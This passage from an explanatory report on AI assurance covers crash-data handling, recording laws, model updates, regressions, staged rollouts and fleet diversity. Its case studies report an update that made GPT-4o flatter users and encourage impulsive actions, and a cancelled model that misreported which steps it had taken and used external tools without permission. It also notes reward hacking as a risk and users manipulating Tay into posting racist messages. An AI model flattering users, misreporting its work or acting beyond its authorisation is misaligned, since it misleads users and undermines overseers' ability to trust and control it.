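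Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's account of what happened to the videos. A full 45-second recording from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., less than five hours after the crash, but the company's system did not notify anyone until 6:28 a.m. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from other data that the taxi had probably moved with the woman underneath. Senior managers knew about the dragging by the end of that morning's meetings, but staff continued to tell reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting her.

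Cruise staff tried to show federal regulators the full video later that morning, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The staff did not mention the dragging, and the company left it out of its written report that afternoon. Cruise gave the regulator a copy of the video the same day but did not correct the report. In 2024 it accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

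Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, though it did not interview the regulators. Its forensic review could not determine for certain which video staff had shown California's Department of Motor Vehicles. An operator should therefore log what it shows investigators and give them the original files instead of relying on a video call.

### The missing Tesla data

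On 25 April 2019, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, killing a woman and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver had bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

After a crash, a Tesla normally packs its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make a video of what the car's systems detected, calculated and commanded. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how the victims' side began asking Tesla for this data in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its index for the car's computer and trip numbers, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

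In late 2024, the plaintiffs' experts recovered the snapshot from the car's computer and found that Tesla had received it after the crash and had it all along. Tesla called its failure to find the data a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding evidence and trying to destroy it. In April 2025, the judge partly granted their request for sanctions.

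Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which is strongly critical of Tesla, uses the trial transcripts to describe the recovered data. The data showed that Autopilot was steering and included no record of an urgent warning to take over. Autopilot stayed on even though the map data marked the area as restricted for automatic steering. These details supported the argument that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot there, as well as the evidence that the driver was not paying attention.

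The jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame, and the verdict came to $243 million. The Spokesman-Review describes the recovered data as a key piece of evidence, though its effect on the verdict is unknown. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal was still pending that July, when the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced a brief supporting the company on the $200 million in punitive damages.

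Even by Tesla's account, a record that survived the crash and reached a server was useless for years because the company could not find it. Operators could reduce this risk by regularly picking a past event at random and trying to retrieve its data. They could also deposit a copy, or at least a checksum and a list of files, with an independent body. The car in Tempe had two sets of recorders from different companies, but in Key Largo the victims' side depended on Tesla's help until the victims' own experts examined the computer.

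### Legal duties to record

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that can keep to a motorway lane without the driver's constant supervision. It requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which records when the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Entries include the time and, where relevant, the reason. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. The data has to survive a serious crash, and manufacturers must protect it against manipulation.

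The records these rules require mainly establish whether the person or the system was driving. The rules do not require the car to store camera images or the model's classifications. In a case like Tempe, the required record could show that the system was on until just before the impact, but not that it repeatedly changed its classification of what was in the road.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and users must keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. Six months could be much too short for a court case. The Key Largo plaintiffs first sued two years after the crash, and requested the crash data two years after that.

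As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The logging duty does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, because the Act leaves their requirements to separate laws for those industries.

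### Privacy

The recordings that help investigators most can also be the most intrusive. The video of the Uber operator was essential evidence, but a camera that films a driver all day also records private conversations and behaviour unrelated to safety. Outside cameras film people who never agreed to take part. EU data protection law limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, so the possibility that recordings might be useful one day is a poor reason to keep everything.

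Protecting privacy can also slow an investigation. A contractor who photographed the Cruise crash scene had instructions to bring the phone to the company's offices instead of uploading the pictures through the usual channel. The contractor believed this was to protect the injured woman's privacy, according to Cruise's report. The pictures, which included a trail of blood along the taxi's path, reached the company's database at about 2:23 a.m.

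Blurring faces before storage would protect bystanders' privacy, but it changes the image, and a pedestrian detector might react differently to a blurred person in a replay. For serious accidents, it would be better to encrypt the original images and give an independent investigator the key after an accident. If there is no accident, the images would be deleted after a short period. The operator could keep the much smaller log of versions, outputs and warnings for longer.

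## Changing a model in service, from 2019

Once investigators have found out why a model failed, engineers usually want to change it. A patch to conventional software often alters only a few lines, so engineers can work out which parts of the program depend on those lines and concentrate their tests there. Retraining a neural network alters almost all of its weights, so any of its behaviour might change, including behaviour unrelated to the reason for the update.

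### Regressions between versions

A regression is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the old runway detector is right on 9,500 of 10,000 test images and the new one on 9,600. The new version might have corrected 300 of the old errors and introduced 200 new ones. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, but half of the new version's 400 errors are regressions.

Regressions may also be concentrated in one kind of image. Suppose 400 of the images show wet runways at dusk, and the old version was wrong on 20 of them. If the new version corrects 10 of these errors and adds 150, it is wrong on 160, or 40%. An airline that often lands on wet runways at dusk would be better off with the old detector.

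Researchers commonly use two measures:

negative flip rate = regressions / all cases

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the example, the negative flip rate is 2% and the compatibility is 97.9%.

In 2019, Bansal and colleagues studied people who decide whether to follow a model's advice. These people learn when they can trust the model, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. The experiments showed that a more accurate model could leave the person and model together performing worse. Bansal and colleagues proposed an extra penalty during retraining:

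total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples the old version got right

A larger λ discourages regressions but can reduce overall accuracy. On three prediction tasks, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates, and the penalty let developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

Yan and colleagues (2021) trained new image classifiers to imitate the old version's outputs, with extra weight on the images it had classified correctly. This reduced regressions, and imitating an ensemble reduced them further without lowering accuracy. For language models, Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on that removed up to 40% of the regressions in updates such as the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

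Developers therefore need to look for regressions as well as try to prevent them. They can keep a list of cases that every version must get right and report results separately for conditions such as rain and dusk. They also have to recalculate whatever they derived from the old model, including its temperature setting, conformal margins and the boxes around its internal values. Otherwise, the new detector would run with monitors built for the old one.

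### Switching to the new version

Ashmore and colleagues describe three ways to switch versions. The simplest is to put the system in a safe state until the update is complete. They suggest that a car should be stationary and locked, with the parking brake on and nobody inside. The maker could also allow updates only in certain places, such as the owner's driveway. An airliner could update at the gate. Finding a safe time to update is harder for a system that has to work day and night, such as a monitor in intensive care.

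Such a system can have two identical channels, one live and one as a backup. Engineers update the backup, make it live and then update the other channel. Leaving the old version on the second channel for a while is sensible, because the system can then return to it almost immediately. But until both channels have the same version, a hardware fault that forces a switch to the other channel also changes the model.

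Some systems can replace code while it is running. Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, has this ability built in. Replacing code this way avoids an interruption, but the new version has to interpret correctly any information the old one stored. If the old detector measured the runway's position from the left edge of a 1,920-pixel image and the new one measures it from the centre, the stored position would be 960 pixels out.

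### Faulty and malicious updates

Ashmore and colleagues compare model updates with aircraft software that engineers load in the field. Both need protection against corrupted files, partial loading, incompatible equipment and accidental activation of the loading function.

A checksum can reveal a corrupted or incomplete file. If the computer writes the new version to spare memory and switches over only after checking it, a power cut leaves the old version intact. The update can also list the cameras, processors and other software it works with, so that the computer can block installation on anything else. To prevent accidental loading, an aircraft could require both weight on its wheels and a command from an engineer.

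To guard against tampering, the developer signs each update with a secret key, and the system verifies the signature with the matching public key. An attacker might still reinstall a genuine old version with a known weakness, so many systems refuse any version number lower than the current one. This also prevents the developer from going back to an old model unless they sign it again under a higher number.

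A signature shows who released an update, but the update can still be faulty. In July 2024, a genuine update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update used 21 inputs, but the installed program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, and people had to repair them by hand. The company had sent it to customers without a staged rollout.

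### Shadow running, staged rollout and rollback

In shadow running, the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one, but the system ignores the new version's outputs. Engineers examine the cases where the two versions disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so in the earlier example engineers would need to label only the disagreements, not all 10,000 images, to find that the new version corrects 300 errors and adds 200.

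Shadow running needs roughly twice the computing power. Like a replay, it can't show what would have happened if the system had used the new outputs. For example, users never see the answers from a chatbot's new version, so nobody learns how they would have responded.

A staged rollout reveals these effects by giving the new version to a small part of the fleet or user base. This group should resemble the rest. A car maker that starts with volunteers in a dry, sunny city will learn little about how the new version performs in snow. Ashmore and colleagues also mention ethical issues. Pedestrians near a car with new software have not agreed to the trial, though its owner may have.

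Companies also stage releases for other reasons. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI first limited this model to businesses so that they could address security vulnerabilities. The interval was much shorter for GPT-6 in ordinary chats. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it began to reach paying users on 7 October and free users the next day. A day is long enough to notice crashes, but probably not slightly worse medical advice.

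Rollback means returning to the old version. Engineers need to keep that version, test the return in advance and decide what would trigger it. They also need to check what else they would lose by rolling back. The Decoder reports that users of OpenAI's free service lost a safety feature when the company removed the router that chose a model for each message. The router had been sending messages with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. OpenAI justified the removal by saying that the default model had become safer by then.

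### How long it takes to gather evidence

Suppose a self-driving car must average less than one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours of driving. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the rule for error-free replays also works for hours of driving, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after t hours without a failure is about 3 / t. A fleet that drives for 30,000 hours without a failure therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. If there is one failure, the fleet needs about 47,000 hours in total to support the same claim.

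The table assumes each vehicle drives ten hours a day. The last column covers a bad update that causes a failure every 1,000 hours.

| Vehicles with the update | Days to reach 30,000 hours | Failures per day from a bad update |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 30 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10 |

A larger group of vehicles provides evidence sooner but does more harm before anyone can react. If the maker needs a day to notice the first failure and withdraw the update, a thousand vehicles will typically have about ten more failures in that time, while ten vehicles will probably have none. The maker could start with ten vehicles to catch gross errors, then add more as evidence accumulates.

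The calculation also assumes that the vehicles drive in representative conditions. A thousand cars can drive 30,000 hours in three days of July without encountering any ice. For rare conditions, the number of days the trial lasts matters as well as the total hours driven.

Frequent updates make the problem worse, because each new version starts with no driving hours of its own. Ten vehicles updated weekly drive 700 hours on each version, which at best shows that failures happen less than about once every 230 hours. Language models can change just as quickly. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol in its programming and office tools on 22 September 2026 and began to release GPT-6.1 Sol there a week later. Evidence from an old version still has some value if the developer can show which behaviour has stayed the same, but that is difficult after retraining.

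### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. The company had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, it trains the model on examples of good answers, then has it write its own answers and reinforces those that score well on several reward signals. This one combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had seemed beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and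 thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different groups of users, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

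Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the update.

The A/B test was a poor reason to overrule the testers, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also one of the new reward signals. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would do well on such a test.

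OpenAI already had a requirement against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has an entire section against it. An assurance case that linked each requirement to its evidence would have shown that there was no evidence for this requirement.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, so most of the monitoring took place after everyone had the update. By Sunday, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

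OpenAI then promised to treat problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to stop a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also said it would announce even subtle changes, since it had not announced this one in advance. These changes are sensible. Giving more weight to testers' judgement is more likely to catch the next unexpected problem, which a test for sycophancy will not catch.

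Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it after complaints, according to The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine's Day*. By the time OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day.

### Two cases from 2026

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes Anthropic made to its programming tool in March and April 2026. Unlike the serving faults of 2025, these were deliberate product changes, though one contained a bug. None altered the model's weights.

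| Change | Introduced | What went wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | Users found the tool less intelligent | 7 April |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | 26 March | A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful | 10 April |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | The quality of its programming fell | 20 April |

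Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by the company's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Weeks of testing had shown no regression from the instruction about length. When Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

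Anthropic now runs broad tests for every change to this system prompt. For changes that might make the model less intelligent, it promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, during which a change runs for a while before it is released more widely. The incident shows why an assurance case should cover the prompt, settings and surrounding software as well as the model, since a claim that named only the model's version would have seemed unaffected by all three changes.

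In another case, OpenAI found the regression before release and, on 28 September 2026, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had and had not taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it also used external tools and services without asking permission. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

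OpenAI stopped the release because of dishonest reporting, which is a problem of behaviour, as it had promised to do after the GPT-4o update. However, the company was also investigating a series of security incidents involving its models, so it is hard to know whether it would have made the same decision under less scrutiny. It plans to build later versions on the same base model and reward the correct behaviour in training. Those versions will need fresh tests, because a model could learn to earn the reward without becoming more honest in other situations.

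### Approving a model or a plan of changes

Regulators of safety-critical products traditionally approve one version and require another review before any significant change. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposed that manufacturers using machine learning could submit a plan for future changes, which the agency would approve together with the device. Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, was an early example in 2020.

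The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in 2023 and final guidance in December 2024, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). In August 2024, the agency proposed similar plans for devices without AI, according to King & Spalding.

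Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it each year with images from new scanners. The new version would have to find at least 92% of collapsed lungs in a protected set of test images, and score no more than two percentage points below the approved version for any age group or type of scanner. The manufacturer would release it to a few hospitals first. The plan would not cover teaching the model to detect pneumonia as well.

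A manufacturer needs a repeatable way to retrain, test and monitor a model before it can promise any of this. Many organisations lacked one in early 2022, according to *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries. Most had no automated process for retraining and redeploying models, and many models in use were not monitored. The respondents were mainly contacts of the researchers' partner companies and people who saw the survey on social media, so medical manufacturers may have been better prepared.

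UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, falls between a freeze and an approved plan. Authorities certify a car maker's system for managing software updates, for up to three years at a time. The maker must protect updates against tampering, check that they are compatible with each vehicle and record each vehicle's software. It must also assess whether each update affects anything the authorities approved. If so, it may need a new or extended approval before release. After a failed or interrupted wireless update, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. Owners must also be told about each update.

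These rules deal well with how an update reaches a car, but they leave the maker to assess much of what makes a learned model difficult to update. Engineers can often show that a change to the radio in a conventional program does not affect the brakes, but they can't show by inspection that a retrained pedestrian detector still recognises people with bicycles.

Freezing a model means that the evidence applies to exactly the version in use. Regulators can examine that version's results instead of trusting a procedure, and users do not face unexpected changes. But a frozen model can become less accurate as the world changes, which happened to the veterans' risk model during its years in service. A manufacturer may also leave a known fault in place if every correction needs a long review.

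An approved plan allows faster corrections. The manufacturer must also choose its pass marks before it has seen the results or spent money on a launch, whereas OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts about GPT-4o when the update was ready to release. But a plan covers only the problems its writers thought of. If a regulator had approved OpenAI's tests of early 2025 as a plan, the sycophantic update would have passed.

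A series of approved updates can also gradually make a model worse. If a rule allows each version to be up to two percentage points less accurate than the last, five updates could lower accuracy by ten points without breaking the rule. In 2021, Feng, Emerson and Simon regularly saw this decline when they simulated simple approval rules. Rules that limited the rate of bad approvals prevented it and still approved most of the useful updates.

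If a model's data is likely to shift, updating it under a plan seems safer than freezing it, provided the plan requires a staged rollout, a tested rollback and a comparison of every update with the version the regulator originally approved, and lets people stop an update for reasons the plan doesn't cover. Freezing makes more sense in stable conditions, where updates help less and can still cause regressions.

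### Learning during operation

Some models change their own weights while they are in use, so engineers cannot test each new version before it runs. A model may get worse at handling rare situations as it adapts to common ones, and an attacker can change its behavior through its inputs. In 2016, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day of its release, and the company took it offline. Accident records would also have to include the model's weights at the time of the accident. The EU AI Act lets high-risk systems continue to learn without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance, but it is hard to predict what a model will learn from future data. For a safety-critical system, it is usually better to collect data during operation, train a new version separately and release it as an ordinary update.

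## Controlling how alike a fleet is, from 2019

When an airline updates its runway detector, it normally puts the same version on every aircraft. If that version has a fault that appears in snow, the first snowfall after the update could make all the detectors fail on the same morning. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly separate vehicles fail together. Fleet-wide diversity is how much the deployed copies of a system differ, and controlling it means deciding how alike they should be.

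*Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems* (Madahar and Ashmore, 2019) covers diversity both within one vehicle and across a fleet. Madahar and Ashmore argue that machine learning can lower the high cost of diverse software and may increase its benefit. Nobody can specify exactly how a car should join a busy road, so two different solutions may each do well in situations where the other does badly. Their framework sets out types of diversity, with the benefits and challenges of each, so that designers can choose deliberately.

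*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises research finding that, for many tasks, developers can train several equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions for the same person. This gives some support to the argument about cost. But models trained on similar data share many errors, so cheap versions may differ less than they seem to.

### Diversity in one vehicle and across a fleet

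*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) uses the term "diverse redundancy" for components with different attributes that perform the same function. Three different detectors that vote inside one aircraft are an example.

If each aircraft in a fleet has only one detector, giving half the aircraft a different version limits how many make the same error, but it doesn't protect the passengers on an aircraft whose detector is wrong. A fleet can also have diversity within each aircraft and none between aircraft. If every aircraft carries the same three detectors, an image that makes their vote wrong on one aircraft will make it wrong on all of them.

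### Why the average is misleading

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, and each has a fault that stops it on one day in 1,000. If the faults are independent, about one car stops each day, and more than five stop on the same day only about once in four and a half years. If all the cars share one fault that strikes at the same rate, the whole fleet stops on one day in 1,000 and no cars stop on the other days. Both cases average one stopped car a day, but a company that planned for that average would have far too few recovery crews on the day the whole fleet stopped.

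Now suppose the company splits the fleet equally between versions whose faults are independent, and its crews can recover 50 cars an hour. The table shows what happens over 1,000 days.

| Versions | Cars stopped by each fault | Expected number of faults | Total time that cars spend stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 hours |
| 2 | 500 | 2 | 5,000 hours |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 hours |

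The average number of stopped cars is the same in every row. Diversity helps here only because the crews are limited, so a car waits longer when many others have stopped too. A second version also gives the company something to switch to while it fixes the first.

If the two versions share half of their faults, the stranded time rises from 5,000 to 7,500 hours, and the whole fleet still stops about once every five and a half years.

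A bigger fleet does not dilute a shared fault. If p is the chance that a car stops on a given day, N is the number of cars and ρ is the correlation between any two cars' failures, then

variance of the share of cars stopped = p × (1 − p) × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ]

With p at one in 1,000 and no correlation, the standard deviation is 0.1% of a fleet of 1,000 and 0.03% of a fleet of 10,000. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 1% for both. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a related result for AI agents that share a model. For a broad class of risk measures, adding agents does not reduce the part of the risk that comes from the shared model.

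### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its driverless taxis spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They had no notable problems with the signals in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service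 at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, almost two per car on average, in which they could not proceed without outside help by the commission's definition. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both mistakenly report more than 1,500 stalled cars. Not all of the stops happened at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself.

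Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and that emergency workers moved a car twice. City records contain at least four incidents of emergency workers moving cars, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation, and seven reports described Waymo cars blocking public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it apparently on hold. The city acknowledges that its records were not designed to measure the cars' effects, and that these effects are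 hard to separate from those of the power cut.

### Identical behaviour and limited help

All the cars followed the same cautious rule, so the blackout produced many similar requests at about the same time. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each extra car could add requests, but only a limited number of people could answer them. In February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo (2026).

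Outsiders cannot calculate exactly how overloaded these workers were. None of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions revealed how often remote staff help their cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). But a queue can form suddenly. For example, 20 workers who each handle one request a minute can keep up with 15 requests a minute. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and a new request waits seven and a half minutes for a worker.

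In this example, the queue would not build up if half the cars ran a version that crossed dark signals without confirmation, because there would be only about 12 or 13 requests a minute. Ten more workers would also prevent it. The requests therefore came together because the cars followed the same rule, and they turned into long waits because there were too few workers. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, put more weight on the company's preparation. He told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

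Different learned models would probably not have helped if they had all followed the same confirmation rule. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and cars with different software can depend on the same network. A stalled car also blocks the cars behind it, whatever software they run. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* proves that a fleet can face a shared risk even when every agent runs a different model, if the agents respond to one another and the strength of the response changes with their surroundings.

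Within three days, Waymo was sending the whole fleet an update that gave the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. By the end of January, it could mark a blacked-out region, which reduces the number of requests, and had an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. These measures address the rule that all the cars shared and the slow reaction to the surge in requests. They would help less in an earthquake that blocked roads and led to different kinds of requests. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added.

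### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some in the middle of busy roads. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that one passenger's 20-minute journey took nearly two hours, and that online videos showed other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis.

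According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article from July, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback that stopped them where they were. Baidu did not explain the cause in the weeks after the outage. If this account is right, the fallback worked as intended in each car but was a poor one for a hundred cars on the main roads of one city. An assurance case for a fallback should cover what happens when the whole fleet uses it at once.

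Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said that their services were running normally in April, so having several operators limited the technical failure. The regulatory consequences still affected every company, as China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to people quoted in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car to cope on its own when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. This could prevent a repeat of what happened in Wuhan more directly than running several versions, which might all need the same connection.

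### When many organisations use one model

Separate organisations can resemble a fleet if they rely on the same supplier. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed computers at many companies at once. Organisations that share a model can also all make the same decision, which is harder to notice than a crash because every system keeps running.

Researchers call heavy reliance on one model "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that a shared way of scoring people can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than separate, less consistent judgements would.

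*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) measured the effect with data on how deployed hiring algorithms treated the same applicants at different employers. Applicants would need to submit 25 applications to bring their chance of rejection by every employer below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier study of 83,000 applications sent to 108 large American firms, the assumption that decisions were independent accurately predicted how often every firm rejected the same applicant. The contrast suggests that the algorithms contribute to these shared rejections, though differences between the applicants and jobs in the two studies might explain part of it.

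It is less clear how much harm this does. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture increases the risk that every decision-maker excludes the same people. They also find that using one algorithm rather than several gives people more influence over decisions about themselves in some ways and less in others. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the disagreement is not simply between two camps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much overall welfare is lost in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk there. But a small average loss can hide a large loss for a few people, just as an average of one stopped car a day can hide a day when the whole fleet stops.

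An organisation can also make its own defences depend on one model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers companies that use the same AI models to write software, protect it and test it for weaknesses. A model that misses a weakness while writing a program may also miss it during testing.

### The case for uniformity

Running one version makes it much easier to gather evidence. In the earlier example, a thousand cars took three days to drive the 30,000 failure-free hours needed for one version. If the company splits the cars equally between two versions, it needs six days, and with ten versions it needs thirty. Engineers also have to repeat the testing, monitor setup and calibration for each version.

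Problems are also easier to correct in a uniform fleet. Jacobs mentions in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 because some of its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. If a company finds such a fault in a uniform fleet, it can send every car the same correction. In a diverse fleet, it has to find out which versions have the fault and perhaps correct each one differently.

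Records from a uniform fleet are also comparable. Ten near-accidents may reveal a pattern if they all occur in one version, rather than looking like bad luck because they are spread over five.

Diversity can also raise the average risk. If the best version has one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours and the second-best has three, giving each to half the fleet doubles the expected number of failures. Passengers in the worse cars would bear most of the extra risk, probably without knowing which version they had. That extra risk is hard to justify for faults that injure people one at a time. A second version makes more sense when both are about equally safe and simultaneous failures would do much more harm than the same number of separate ones.

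### What operators can control

The survey lists controlling fleet-wide diversity as both a method and an open challenge. Operators can take several sensible steps, but these are not yet a complete method, because there is no accepted measure of how alike a fleet is and no rule for how alike it should be. There is also very little evidence from real fleets that deliberately running several versions reduces harm.

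An operator can begin with an inventory of what each vehicle runs and depends on. The inventory should cover rules, settings, maps, sensors, networks, cloud services and remote staff as well as model versions, because a list of model versions alone would not have included the main causes of the San Francisco and Wuhan failures. The operator would use it mainly to find out within minutes, for example, which cars would stop if a particular service failed.

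Version names can still make a fleet look more diverse than it is. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's language models with different names and sizes gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, which is consistent with one being based on the other. Across the three datasets they studied, known features of the models, such as developer, architecture and accuracy, explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in how much their errors agreed.

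It is therefore better to measure shared errors directly. Tieman and Markou use this ratio for language models:

overlap = cases where both give the same wrong answer / cases where at least one is wrong

Suppose two runway detectors are each wrong on 400 of 10,000 images, and make the same error on 100 images. The overlap is 100 / 700, or 14%. If their errors were independent, the overlap would be no more than about 2%.

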